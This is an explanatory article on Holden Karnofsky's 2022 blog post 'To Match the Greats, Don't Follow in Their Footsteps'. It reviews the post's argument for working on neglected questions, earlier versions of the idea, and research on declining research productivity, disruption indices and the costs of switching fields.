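# Karnofsky's "To Match the Greats, Don't Follow in Their Footsteps": the case for working on neglected questions

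## What does the post argue?

*To Match the Greats, Don't Follow In Their Footsteps* is a blog post from 11 February 2022 by Holden Karnofsky, an American grantmaker who now works on AI safety. He argues that history's most admired innovators succeeded partly because they worked in fields that few people had yet entered, so anyone who hopes to equal them should think twice before entering the same fields today. On this view, the next Einstein is probably not a physicist. The post takes about five minutes to read and consists mostly of examples. Its supporting evidence is in a series of longer posts published on the same blog, Cold Takes, in the preceding weeks.

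Working out which problems other people overlook was part of Karnofsky's job. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most effective ones to donors. He then co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and was its co-CEO when he wrote the post. The Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky* ranks the organization among the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015. In January 2025, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*, he joined the AI company Anthropic, whose president is his wife, Daniela Amodei. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, he led the work on the February 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

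### The series behind the post

In *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, the opening post of the series, Karnofsky asked why nobody has surpassed Beethoven in some 200 years, when far more people now have the food, schooling and equipment a composer needs. He saw the same puzzle in science and literature. He called this pattern innovation stagnation, meaning that the best-regarded figures come disproportionately from long ago even though the number of people able to produce top work has grown enormously.

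Karnofsky considered three explanations. The golden age hypothesis is that some past cultures were better than ours at producing innovation, in which case we should find out what they did and restore it. The bad taste hypothesis is that critics overrate past work, including Beethoven's. The innovation as mining hypothesis is that people use up a field's easier ideas first, so the same output takes more and more effort. Based on charts of acclaimed work going back to 1400, Karnofsky thought mining was most of the explanation. In *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*, he conceded that he had given bad taste too little weight.

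That concession weakens *To Match the Greats* less than one might expect. People who arrive early get the easy ideas if ideas run out, and the reputation if critics are biased towards founders, so arriving early helps someone who wants acclaim in either case. The golden age hypothesis is a more serious threat to the argument, because if Einstein's advantage was a healthier scientific culture, leaving physics would not bring it back.

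The mining hypothesis also changes what counts as a great achievement. If innovators are like miners, they find ideas that were already there and that someone else would have had a chance to find later, so their contribution is the time they save. In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, Karnofsky writes that people tend to imagine innovation as conjuring instead, where an idea comes out of thin air and the world owes all its enjoyment of the idea to the person who had it. His example is ScienceHeroes.com, which credits each scientist with every life their technology ever saved.

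The two pictures imply different fates for a clone of Shakespeare living today. If Shakespeare was a conjurer, his clone should do as well in any century. Karnofsky doubts this, and guesses that the clone would at best have a career like that of Aaron Sorkin, the screenwriter who created *The West Wing*.

Karnofsky draws another consequence from the mining analogy, though not in *To Match the Greats*. He suggests that being very far ahead of one's time should perhaps count as a miss, because if an idea sat unused for decades, somebody else could have found it in that time with no loss to the world. This matters for the post's argument, since a question may be neglected because nobody can use the answer yet.

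### The argument in steps

Karnofsky calls his examples "riffs" and never lays the reasoning out formally. As steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. To be as revolutionary as Einstein or Darwin, a person needed great talent and also a field that was not yet crowded or well established.
2. The fields in which those people worked are now crowded, and the problems left in them are harder.
3. Someone equally talented who enters one of those fields today lacks the open field, so the next figure of comparable stature will probably turn up somewhere else.
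4. A person who wants to match the greats should therefore not copy their choice of field.

Karnofsky states step 1 in a weaker and a stronger form. He first writes that an uncrowded field "helped an awful lot", and in the next sentence that a newcomer to a prestigious field lacks "one of the essential ingredients". The second claim implies that no physicist, however gifted, can become the next Einstein, while the first implies only that the odds are longer. He repeatedly uses "probably" in his examples, which suggests that he means the weaker claim.

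The gap between steps 3 and 4 matters more. Step 3 is a prediction about where a rare person will appear, while step 4 is advice to a reader choosing what to do. Karnofsky moves between them without saying so. His title is advice, but nearly all his examples are predictions of the form "the next so-and-so probably won't". The prediction could be true and the advice still bad. For example, if nine of the next ten great figures work outside the established arts and sciences, but so do 999 of every 1,000 ambitious people, then an ambitious person has about a hundred times better odds of becoming a great figure by working inside those fields. These numbers are invented, but Karnofsky gives none that rule them out.

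### The examples

Einstein is the example that best fits the steps. Karnofsky notes that relativity grew out of a puzzle only 18 years old, presumably the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which tried to detect the Earth's motion through the medium that physicists thought carried light. Many of today's puzzles in physics are several decades old, and large numbers of scientists have worked on them with billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Karnofsky argues that a patent clerk, as Einstein was in 1905, would not "have a prayer" of solving them. He adds that the theory that eventually resolves these puzzles probably won't be as important as Einstein's, so even someone brilliant enough to find it would probably achieve less than Einstein did.

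Karnofsky then turns from discovery to fame, using the example of Babe Ruth, the baseball star of the 1920s. He thinks that Mike Trout, a current player, is probably better than Ruth in every way, and that the reader has probably not heard of Trout. According to a footnote, Trout's career average was 9.6 wins above replacement per 162 games, the length of a season, against 10.5 for Ruth. The statistic estimates how many more games a team wins with a given player than with a readily available substitute, so it measures players against the standard of their own day. Trout therefore stood out almost as much as Ruth did, against far better opponents.

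This example fits the argument slightly awkwardly, because home runs can't be used up by earlier players, and Trout was far better than his peers even though the competition had improved. But he lacks Ruth's renown, so Karnofsky suggests that today's Ruth would be someone who takes up a less popular sport, plays it in a new way and draws more people than the rest of the sport combined, as Tiger Woods did in golf and as the fighter Ronda Rousey for a while seemed likely to do.

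The examples of Beethoven and Shakespeare combine the two ideas. Orchestral music and plays may be "tapped out", which is the mining point again, and they no longer reach the largest audience, as they did at the time. So the next Beethoven might run a television series, or might come along shortly after video games become a respected art form. The work might not even look like art. Karnofsky mentions web design, advertising and Charli d'Amelio, then the most-followed person on TikTok, and imagines future academics studying her and marvelling that nobody gathers so many followers any more. This reads as a joke at the expense of people who pine for golden ages.

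Neil Armstrong is the extreme case. Only one person can be first to set foot on another world, and Karnofsky doubts that the first person on Mars will cause the same excitement. On who could fill the role in the near future, he writes "Maybe no one." The opportunity Armstrong had is gone, and there may be no comparable one in another field. Armstrong is also a poor model for leaving established institutions. Although his achievement was new, he reached the Moon through a highly competitive career, as an employee of one of the largest government programmes of his time.

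Karnofsky takes another example from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom became known there for crucial considerations, insights that would, if true, change one's goals entirely. Karnofsky suggests that the next Bostrom may instead be someone who makes a lot of progress on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

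### Where to look instead

Karnofsky only tentatively suggests where today's Einstein might be. One possibility is anthropic reasoning, the study of what we can infer from the fact that we exist to make observations, which he describes as weird and low in prestige. Another is the research of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments to find out who predicts world events well and why. Karnofsky credits him with more or less inventing a field. Both are plausible examples of neglected questions, meaning important ones that few people are working on. But Tetlock is a university professor, and much of the writing on anthropic reasoning comes from academic philosophers, so people can work on an unconventional question while holding a conventional job.

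Karnofsky is most excited by the person who resembles nobody before them. He guesses that this person is asking questions that aren't already widely discussed and isn't following an established career track. He doubts that they are an "artist" or a "scientist", because anyone recognisable as one probably belongs to a long tradition with plenty of mentors and well-defined goals. People in such traditions can explain their work to their extended family without awkwardness, and his one bet is that the most legendary breakthroughs won't come from fields like that. The bet is a fairly weak guide to action. It rules out some fields, but many occupations are awkward to explain to family, and most of them will never produce a breakthrough.

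Karnofsky adds in a footnote that he is describing art and science today, not throughout history. He needs this qualification because Beethoven was recognisable as a composer in his own lifetime, and a rule that applied to every era would imply that Beethoven should have done something else.

Two weeks earlier, Karnofsky had discussed a difficulty for this advice that he does not return to in the post. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen had responded to the earlier posts by pointing out that new fields can open new golden ages. Alan Turing, for example, was working in what must have seemed an obscure branch of logic when he found a field full of easy discoveries. Karnofsky replied that Turing was an outlier. In Wikipedia's list of natural and formal sciences, he counted six that had reached their modern form by the 1600s and only three or four that dated from the 1800s or 1900s. If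 he is right, major new fields are getting scarcer relative to the number of people who could found them, which makes the advice to work on neglected questions harder to follow.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The advice is much older than the blog. In *Conjectures on Original Composition* (1759), the English poet Edward Young told writers to imitate Homer's method rather than the *Iliad*: "The less we copy the renowned Antients, we shall resemble them the more." He also anticipated part of the case for being early, remarking that the first ancients deserved no credit for originality because they had nobody to imitate.

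Young thought originals were so rare because great examples absorb our attention, bias our judgement and frighten us out of using our own powers. This is the opposite of the mining explanation, in which earlier writers have already taken the most accessible ideas, and Young expressly denied that "the Writer's harvest is over". He wanted poets to keep writing poetry but stop copying other poets, though he admitted that a writer who leaves the usual path may fail.

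The investor Peter Thiel's business book *Zero to One* (2014) opens with a closer match in wording: "The next Bill Gates will not build an operating system." Thiel distinguishes copying what works, which takes the world "from 1 to n", from creating something new, which takes it from 0 to 1, and he advises founders to escape competition. He is blunter than Karnofsky, who includes a "probably". He also seems to disagree with Karnofsky about the cause. Karnofsky lists him among those who appear to hold something like the golden age view, because Thiel has blamed stagnation on over-regulation and on the discouraging effect of past failures. Three writers therefore give similar advice based on different diagnoses, which is some reason to think the advice could hold even if the mining hypothesis is wrong.

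### Reception

The post seems to have attracted little discussion. In *Comments for shorter Cold Takes pieces*, Karnofsky (2021) set up an Effective Altruism Forum thread where readers could reply to a placeholder for each piece. He added the placeholder for *To Match the Greats* on 3 February 2022, eight days before publication. A stored copy of the thread shows no replies to it, although it includes comments on other posts from as late as March 2023.

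Readers also commented on other posts in the series. Under the placeholder for Karnofsky's *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, Kai Williams argued that sequels disappoint largely because only unusually good originals get them, so the next instalment tends to fall back towards the average even if ideas haven't run out. Karnofsky's post on reader reactions left open whether the best performer should stand out less as a field fills up. Ben Wōden replied that this depends on how ability is distributed. As the number of competitors rises, the gap between the best and the second best shrinks if ability follows a normal distribution, but grows if it follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of extreme values. Wōden expected critical acclaim to be log-normal, which would make the best performer stand out more in a larger field.

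Direct responses to *To Match the Greats* elsewhere are hard to find, though there may have been some on Twitter, where part of the reaction to the earlier posts took place.

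## Were the great innovators helped by uncrowded fields?

Karnofsky presents the data behind *To Match the Greats* in *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, for which he counted acclaimed people and works across several centuries. Economists and sociologists have separately measured whether research becomes less productive as it expands.

### Counting acclaimed figures

Karnofsky used the opinions of professional critics because the puzzle about Beethoven concerns critical reputation. He took lists of significant figures in science, philosophy, art, literature and music from 1400 to 1950 and charted how many belonged to each period. He also tried weighting the figures by acclaim, so that Beethoven counted about ten times as much as Prokofiev, but this barely changed the charts.

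The raw totals increase up to 1950, so they show no stagnation. Karnofsky then divided them by the total population of the countries concerned. Science per head still increased. Art, literature and music were perhaps 50% more productive per head between about 1450 and 1650 than in the centuries that followed, a difference he did not find very impressive. A clear decline appeared only when he divided by effective population, the number of people with enough education, health and opportunity to have a realistic chance of doing top work. He estimated its growth in two ways, using measures such as literacy, urbanisation, extreme poverty and university degrees, and the two estimates mostly led to similar conclusions.

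An invented example shows how much depends on this divisor. Suppose a region has 100 million people and 10 acclaimed figures in one century, and 400 million people and 40 acclaimed figures in a later one. Output per head is the same in both. Suppose also that 2% of people in the earlier century had a realistic chance of doing top work, which makes an effective population of 2 million and 5 acclaimed figures per million. The later century then looks like this:

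| Share with a realistic chance, later century | Effective population | Acclaimed figures per million | Change from earlier century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 million | 5 | none |
| 4% | 16 million | 2.5 | down by half |
| 20% | 80 million | 0.5 | down by nine-tenths |

When output per head is flat, the measured decline equals the factor by which the eligible share of the population has grown. Karnofsky says that any allowance for better health and education will therefore produce some decline. He is right, but the size of the decline also matters, because critics' bias could more easily explain a halving than a fall of nine-tenths. He says that effective population is very hard to quantify and that the amount of stagnation one finds is very sensitive to it.

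Ben Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested that perhaps one person in 10 million is a top innovator, however many people go to school. The first row of the table uses this assumption, and the stagnation disappears. Karnofsky found it hard to believe, because nutrition and contact with other innovators ought to matter, and because innovation was so concentrated in particular places for much of history. Of the 72 significant figures in his data from before 400 BCE, 66 were Greek. The lists have a Western bias, but it would have to be enormous to produce that ratio from a fixed share of geniuses. A weaker version of Todd's idea is harder to dismiss, namely that doubling the number of graduates need not double the number of potential Einsteins if the most gifted people were already the most likely to get an education.

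Ancient Greece is also the best candidate for a golden age, since it produced far more acclaimed figures per head than any later society in the data. Karnofsky thinks it was simply the first place where this kind of intellectual work was in high demand. He compares the situation to a jigsaw puzzle, where the first person to work on it may make the most noteworthy progress without having the best technique. This is plausible, though a single case can't separate the advantage of being first from that of an unusual culture.

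The data get worse after 1950. Karnofsky found no credible ranking that includes both Beethoven and Kanye West, so he used lists of the top 1,000 films, the top 1,000 albums, the top 100 television shows and the top 100 video games. Acclaimed films and albums become scarcer just before television and games pick up. The number of acclaimed works in each medium, adjusted for effective population, generally declines after an initial peak, but he writes that he doesn't "particularly stand behind" these charts. He doesn't believe that the number of great films has been falling since before 1970, or that popular music collapsed after 1980.

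Karnofsky's longest single series covers books from 1400 to the present. Shakespeare accounts for much of a large peak in fiction around 1600, but books have a second peak even without him. Film also has a second peak, at about the time colour became standard. These exceptions matter for the career advice because they suggest that a new technology can reopen an old field to the people already in it.

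None of these charts measures how crowded a field was when each person entered it. Karnofsky comes closest when he remarks that the very top performers on most of his lists tend to come from early in a field's history. We would expect this if his premise were right, but also if critics favour founders.

### Critics' taste and attention

There is good evidence that critics favour the past. Karnofsky charted well-known rankings of the best baseball and basketball players and found that they also lean towards earlier eras, although he has little doubt that the standard of play has improved a lot in both sports. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, pointed him to a comparison of *Rolling Stone* magazine's lists of the 500 best songs from 2004 and 2021. In both lists, popular music peaked a few decades in the past, but the peak was about seven years later in the 2021 list. If only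 the quality of the songs mattered, the peak should not have moved. Film critics' tastes seem to change less, since the average release year of the top ten in the *Sight and Sound* polls, held once a decade, has stayed around 1945.

Another reader, Jeff Sackmann, argued that Beethoven is so prominent in Western classical music partly because so much of it builds on his work. Some other talented composer might have filled the same role, but nobody living today can, because the role requires generations of followers.

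Several readers thought good new work was being overlooked because there is too much of it for people to keep up with. One reader, Vadim A., imagined that a few centuries ago 100 serious books came out in a year and educated people read 50 of them. Today there might be 10,000, of which 500 find a fair number of readers, so thousands of books as good as the old classics would go unnoticed. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably a big part of the explanation. But he replied that the very best works now come from a much larger pool, so they should still be getting more acclaim, and his data don't show that they are. His reply holds even with Vadim's numbers, since critics would be choosing from 500 books rather than 50. It fails only if critics judge new work by a different standard from old work, and the *Rolling Stone* lists suggest that they do.

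In the end Karnofsky conceded that if we could set reputation aside, we might find that art has not stagnated and that we are "swimming in impressive art". He made no similar concession about science and technology, where he still thought that growth would fall without more innovators.

Karnofsky thinks early arrivals have a real advantage even in art, not just one created by critics' mistakes. *How artistic ideas could get harder to find* proposes that people enjoy a work less when it closely resembles one they already know. People who know *Star Wars* would probably enjoy a slightly improved copy less than watching the original again. Each admired work therefore leaves later artists with fewer options. This may not be a problem for artists who only want to impress devoted fans of innovation, or for those who only want to sell, but it is for those who want to be both original and widely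 accessible, as Beethoven and Shakespeare were. Karnofsky suggests testing the idea by telling some people that work A influenced work B, telling others the reverse, and comparing their ratings. Without results from a test like this, the idea remains a reasonable guess.

Karnofsky seems to have kept his view of science. In August 2025 he discussed early innovators with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*. According to an online summary of the episode, he still attributed their outsized impact to the mining effect, but thought that many more minds, possibly including AI systems, could outweigh it.

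### Research effort and its returns

For science and technology after 1930, Karnofsky relied on Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study that doesn't depend on critics. The economists start from an identity:

growth rate of productivity = research productivity × research effort

The economists measure research effort as the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. Research productivity is growth per effective researcher, so if growth stays constant while the effective number of researchers rises, research productivity falls in proportion.

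The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found the same trend in farming. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reads the figures as showing that research effort on corn and soybeans rose six-fold or more without a matching acceleration in yields. Across the US economy, the number of researchers has risen sharply while productivity growth has not.

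These results depend on measuring ideas in percentages. A doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip, and a recent one adds billions. If we counted each idea as a fixed number of transistors, chip researchers would appear far more productive now than in the 1970s. Percentages make sense for studying economic growth, but it isn't obvious that they're right for judging whether great discoveries have become rarer.

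Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that the identity divides this year's growth by this year's researchers, whereas research adds to a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth over many years and partly goes out of date. Some agricultural research, for example, may go into keeping yields from falling as pests adapt. It would look unproductive in these figures even if it succeeded.

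For Karnofsky's purposes, the study is good evidence that the average newcomer to a long-running line of research makes a smaller percentage improvement than the average pioneer did. It is weaker evidence about exceptional people. The average may have fallen because the easy ideas are gone or because too many people are working on the same ideas, and the study can't separate these two explanations.

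### Large fields and disruptive papers

Johan Chu and James Evans tested the effect of crowding more directly in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). They analysed 90 million papers and found that when a field published more papers per year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well cited, the list of most-cited papers changed more slowly, and a new paper was less likely ever to join it. An immunologist's response to the study, *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, describes such a field as ossified.

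Chu and Evans attribute this to limited attention. Readers with too many papers to read fall back on well-known ones, which makes it hard for a new idea to gain a following. This resembles Vadim's point about books, but here it supports Karnofsky's argument. If a crowded field still has plenty of good new ideas but nobody notices them, an ambitious person has a reason to work elsewhere even if the mining hypothesis is false. However, the evidence is correlational, and large fields also tend to be old, so some of the effect may come from age.

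A more famous study has run into trouble. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, published in *Nature* in 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the CD index, which compares three groups of later papers, usually those from the next five years:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F = 6, B = 2 and R = 12, the score is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a high score is supposed to mean that a paper has made earlier work irrelevant. Park and his co-authors found that average scores had fallen steeply since the middle of the twentieth century.

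A paper with no recorded references scores 1 if anybody cites it, because B and R are then zero. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that a bug in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers with a score of 1 from the study's histograms, though they remained in its averages. Without these papers, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents shrank substantially. Holst and colleagues then looked up 100 papers that a similar database, SciSciNet, listed as having no references, and found that 93 had some. Such errors are more common in older records, so better record-keeping could look like declining disruption.

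*Nature* published a version of this critique on 12 August 2026, together with a reply. The critique's title had become milder, saying only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, still reported that almost all of the decline disappears after correction, but added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. According to INSEAD, Park's business school, the original researchers maintain that the decline remains large when they use their critics' dataset and statistical model.

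Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) found in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010 after they excluded zero-reference papers. A fifth of the works they could match in the critics' sample weren't research. These included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which one wouldn't expect to cite anything. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, the main database of the 2023 study. Web of Science had recorded the references correctly for 45 of those 48.

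That is a strong answer on data quality, and some decline probably remains, but its size is harder to judge. Using the critics' regression, Park and colleagues find that the score fell by 0.082, which they compare to the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. But the index runs from −1 to 1, so the comparison may equally show that it barely distinguishes Nobel-winning work from the rest. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index altogether, arguing that its users overlook the complexity of citation as a social practice.

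The index is also problematic as evidence about crowding because a busier literature can lower scores by itself. If 20 more papers in the earlier example cite only the references, R rises from 12 to 32 and the score falls from 0.2 to 0.1, although the paper's own reception hasn't changed. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reports that the trend looks different once R is left out, while Park and colleagues find a persistent decline without it. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025) that the growing volume of citations pushes average scores down over time. After their reanalysis, they suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015, as The Economist reported in *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*.

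*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the co-authors, and many of the studies use similar indices and databases, so they are not 105 independent tests. But some don't use citations, including one that measured similarities between 4,114 car models and found that earlier models were more likely to be disruptive. The exceptions to the decline may be the most useful evidence for Karnofsky, because they often come from young or fast-changing fields. For example, disruptiveness rose in fetal surgery, and in AI research after 2014. This is roughly what one would expect if open fields help, although a study of AI patents found a decline over the past two decades.

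Another study in the inventory found that the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher et al., 2023) found that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980. In Karnofsky's own charts, too, total output holds up and declines only relative to the number of people trying. On this evidence, people still produce great work in crowded fields, but any one entrant's chance of doing so has probably fallen.

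### Einstein in 1905

Einstein, the post's best-known example, doesn't fit the premise neatly. Physics in 1905 was an established discipline with university chairs, specialist journals and, since 1901, a Nobel Prize. Einstein was also less of an outsider than "patent clerk" suggests. He had trained at the Zurich polytechnic, had been publishing in *Annalen der Physik*, a leading journal, since 1901, and completed a doctoral thesis in 1905. He took the patent office job after failing to find an academic post.

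But historians estimate that there were only one to two thousand physicists worldwide around 1900, fewer than the number of authors on some single papers from CERN's large experiments today. Einstein therefore entered a field that was well established but uncrowded by modern standards, whereas Karnofsky writes of fields that weren't "too crowded or well-established", as if the two went together.

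The claim that an 18-year-old puzzle prompted relativity is also doubtful. Einstein's 1905 paper opens with a different problem. Moving a magnet past a coil of wire produces the same current as moving the coil past the magnet, yet the physics of the day explained the two cases differently. The paper then mentions failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the supposed medium of light, but doesn't name Michelson and Morley. The historian Gerald Holton argued in 1969 that their experiment played at most a small and indirect part in Einstein's thinking. Others give it more weight, citing notes of a 1922 lecture in Kyoto where Einstein apparently recalled knowing of Michelson's result as a student. Einstein's recollections were inconsistent, so the matter may never be settled. If the real puzzle was the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, it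 was about 40 years old, and so less different from today's decades-old puzzles.

Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré, two of the most eminent theorists in Europe, were also working on the problem that led Einstein to special relativity, and Lorentz had published much of the necessary mathematics by 1904. But neither had discarded the ether and rebuilt the theory from a new definition of simultaneity. Einstein took an untried approach to a question that leading physicists were already asking.

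Einstein's other great proposal of 1905 supports Karnofsky's argument better. Max Planck had introduced quanta of energy in 1900 to explain the radiation from hot bodies, and few physicists saw how deep a problem this raised. Einstein proposed that light itself comes in quanta, an idea most of his colleagues resisted until the 1920s. This was a neglected question within a prestigious field, so Einstein could work on it without leaving physics, though he had far fewer competitors in the field than a physicist has now.

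## Does it follow that an ambitious person should seek a neglected question?

Even if most great innovators worked in uncrowded fields, someone planning a career needs to know what share of the people who chose such fields became great, which requires counting everyone who tried. Biographers write about Darwin, not about naturalists who spent decades on an obscure question and found nothing. A physicist who never makes a discovery still leaves a job title and some papers, so failures are probably easier to find in crowded fields than in uncrowded ones. This makes obscure questions look more promising than they are, and nobody knows by how much.

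The answer also depends on what the ambitious person wants. Karnofsky's title is about matching the greats, which means raising the chance of an extreme success. Someone who mainly wants to be useful should care about their expected contribution, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A long shot can raise the chance of extreme success while lowering the expected contribution. Someone who only wants to be the next Darwin loses little by gambling, because they would count a solid but unremarkable career as a failure anyway. Most people have more to lose, because they would value the solid career.

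But the mining picture of innovation gives people who care about their contribution a separate reason to like neglected questions. If an innovator's contribution is how much sooner a discovery arrives, the winner of a race in a crowded field may contribute little, because a rival would have made the same discovery a few months later. On a neglected question, the discovery might otherwise have taken decades longer, so the contribution is larger as long as somebody can use the answer.

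### Two fields compared

A simple model with invented numbers shows how strong the case for neglected questions can be. Suppose the value a newcomer adds is the importance of the field divided by the number of people in it. A field of importance 100 with 10,000 workers gives 0.01, while a field of importance 5 with 20 workers gives 0.25, which is 25 times as much. The small field might turn out to be worthless. If its chance of being worth anything is p, the newcomer's expected value is 0.25p, which exceeds 0.01 whenever p is above 4%. Someone could therefore be right to work on a question even if they think it is very probably a dead end.

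This result depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. Dividing by the number of workers is roughly right if a field's total output grows with the logarithm of its workforce, so that every doubling adds the same amount. If output grew with the square root of the workforce instead, marginal value would be importance divided by twice the square root of the number of workers. It would then be 0.50 in the large field and 0.56 in the small one, and the small field would need an 89% chance of being worth anything to match the large one. The evidence that ideas get harder to find suggests that returns diminish, but it doesn't show which curve a particular field follows.

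The model also leaves out what neglect might indicate about importance. People may have avoided a question because it doesn't matter or because nobody can answer it. Suppose that 5% of the questions that look like the small field are good ones, and that an able person who examines a question recognises a good one half the time and never mistakes a bad one for a good one. If nobody has examined the question, the chance that it is good is 5%, just enough to justify working on it. If one such person has examined it and rejected it, the chance falls to about 2.6%, which isn't enough. So it is worth finding out whether other people rejected a question or never considered it.

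A field of twenty people also can't offer a newcomer much. Karnofsky treats mentors and well-defined goals as signs that a field is established, but beginners need both. A new field may have no journals, no regular funding and nobody qualified to point out when a line of work is going wrong, so a mistake that colleagues in physics would catch in weeks could waste years of work. The first few people may therefore achieve less than those who join once there is a community, in which case the value of each additional person would rise for a while before it fell.

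### What happens to researchers who take risks

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013; final version 2015) provides some evidence on how unconventional choices turn out. It studied biomedical chemistry using about 6.5 million abstracts. The researchers built a network linking chemicals that had appeared in the same article, classified each new article by what it added to the network, and counted the citations it received in its first three years.

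| Type of project | What it adds | Mean citations | Break-even chance of success, relative to a repeat project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Only links that were already known | 8.38 | 100% |
| New | At least one new link, but no new chemicals | 11.00 | 76% |
| Jump | At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

The last column is needed because the averages leave out projects that never led to a publication. If a repeat project has an 80% chance of getting published, a jump needs at least a 52% chance to earn as many citations in expectation. Foster and colleagues had no data on failures, but they judged it unlikely that novel projects do that well, and concluded that repeating known links is the better strategy for maximising citations. The history of great innovators also leaves out failures, but here we can calculate how common they would have to be to cancel the reward. The three-year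 window may also understate the reward for novel projects if they are slow to gain recognition.

Foster and colleagues collected about 241,000 articles that winners of 137 prizes wrote in the 30 years before their awards. These articles introduced new chemicals more often than other articles did. The difference was small in absolute terms but substantial relative to a low baseline. This is what we would expect if risky choices reduce the average reward but improve the odds of an exceptional one. However, prizewinners are again a sample of successes, and the study does not show whether they take more risks, see further ahead or are luckier.

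Chemistry has many thousands of researchers, so a chemical that nobody has studied is a neglected question in a crowded field. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about choosing unusual questions within a discipline, but almost no evidence about leaving a discipline.

In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues studied what happens when researchers move away from their earlier subjects. For millions of papers, they compared the journals cited in a researcher's new paper with those cited in the same person's recent work. The less the two overlapped, the larger the pivot. Papers with the smallest pivots were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year 7.4% of the time, against 2.2% for papers with the largest. They found this loss of impact, the pivot penalty, in patents too, and among researchers who turned to COVID-19,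 a subject that was obviously important and new to everybody in 2020.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but thought that the benefits of pivoting needed more attention, that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty, and that fields might have been a better basis for the measure than journals. Timing seems especially relevant to neglected questions, because a paper can't collect many citations until others start working on the subject.

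The larger problem is that a pivot is a move away from what one knows, not necessarily into an uncrowded area. A biologist who takes up machine learning makes a large pivot into one of the busiest fields, while a physicist who spends a whole career on one unpopular problem doesn't pivot at all. The penalty is therefore a reason for caution among established researchers who would have to abandon their expertise, but it is much less relevant to a student who has little to abandon.

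Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied people closer to that position. They analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university, 38.5% of them in a different subject from the applicant's previous degree. After they controlled for grades and other characteristics, the average pivot was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, against a baseline of 15%. Among students who enrolled, the average pivoter's rate of graduating at any given time was 10.7% lower. Pivoters published and were cited about as much as other students, so the overall disadvantage was modest.

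Xiang and colleagues also checked whether pivoting, though risky, raises the chance of exceptional success. On their main measure, pivoters were no more likely than others to be in the top 20% of their cohort for publications or citations. This is evidence against the idea that outsiders have an edge, but it doesn't rule out an advantage among one-in-a-million scientists like Einstein. The study also didn't measure how crowded each field was, and the most common of the larger pivots was from physics to astronomy, which is not a neglected subject.

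A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. The effect wasn't statistically significant on the main measure, but it was on two alternative measures. If the effect holds up, a person moving to an unfamiliar field should first find someone in it who will recommend them, which is hard when almost nobody works on it.

Together, these studies favour a neglected question close to what a person already knows. Einstein's work on light quanta addressed such a question.

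### Unexplored ground in crowded fields

In *Fashionable Problems*, the essayist and investor Paul Graham (2019) argues that even fields where many people have worked hard are mostly unexplored, because everyone has worked on similar things. He recommends that ambitious people look for problems in fields that others believe to be finished. He thinks a new approach is worth more there because the field it applies to is so large. Graham agrees with Karnofsky that people should avoid popular questions, but he doesn't think they have to avoid popular fields to do so.

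The chemistry study gives him some support. Untried links between known chemicals outnumbered established ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008, yet the share of research that explored new links barely changed. Foster and colleagues caution that most of the untried links may be impossible or not worth testing, so the figures don't show that good questions are equally abundant. Still, they suggest that chemists responded little to the growing number of options.

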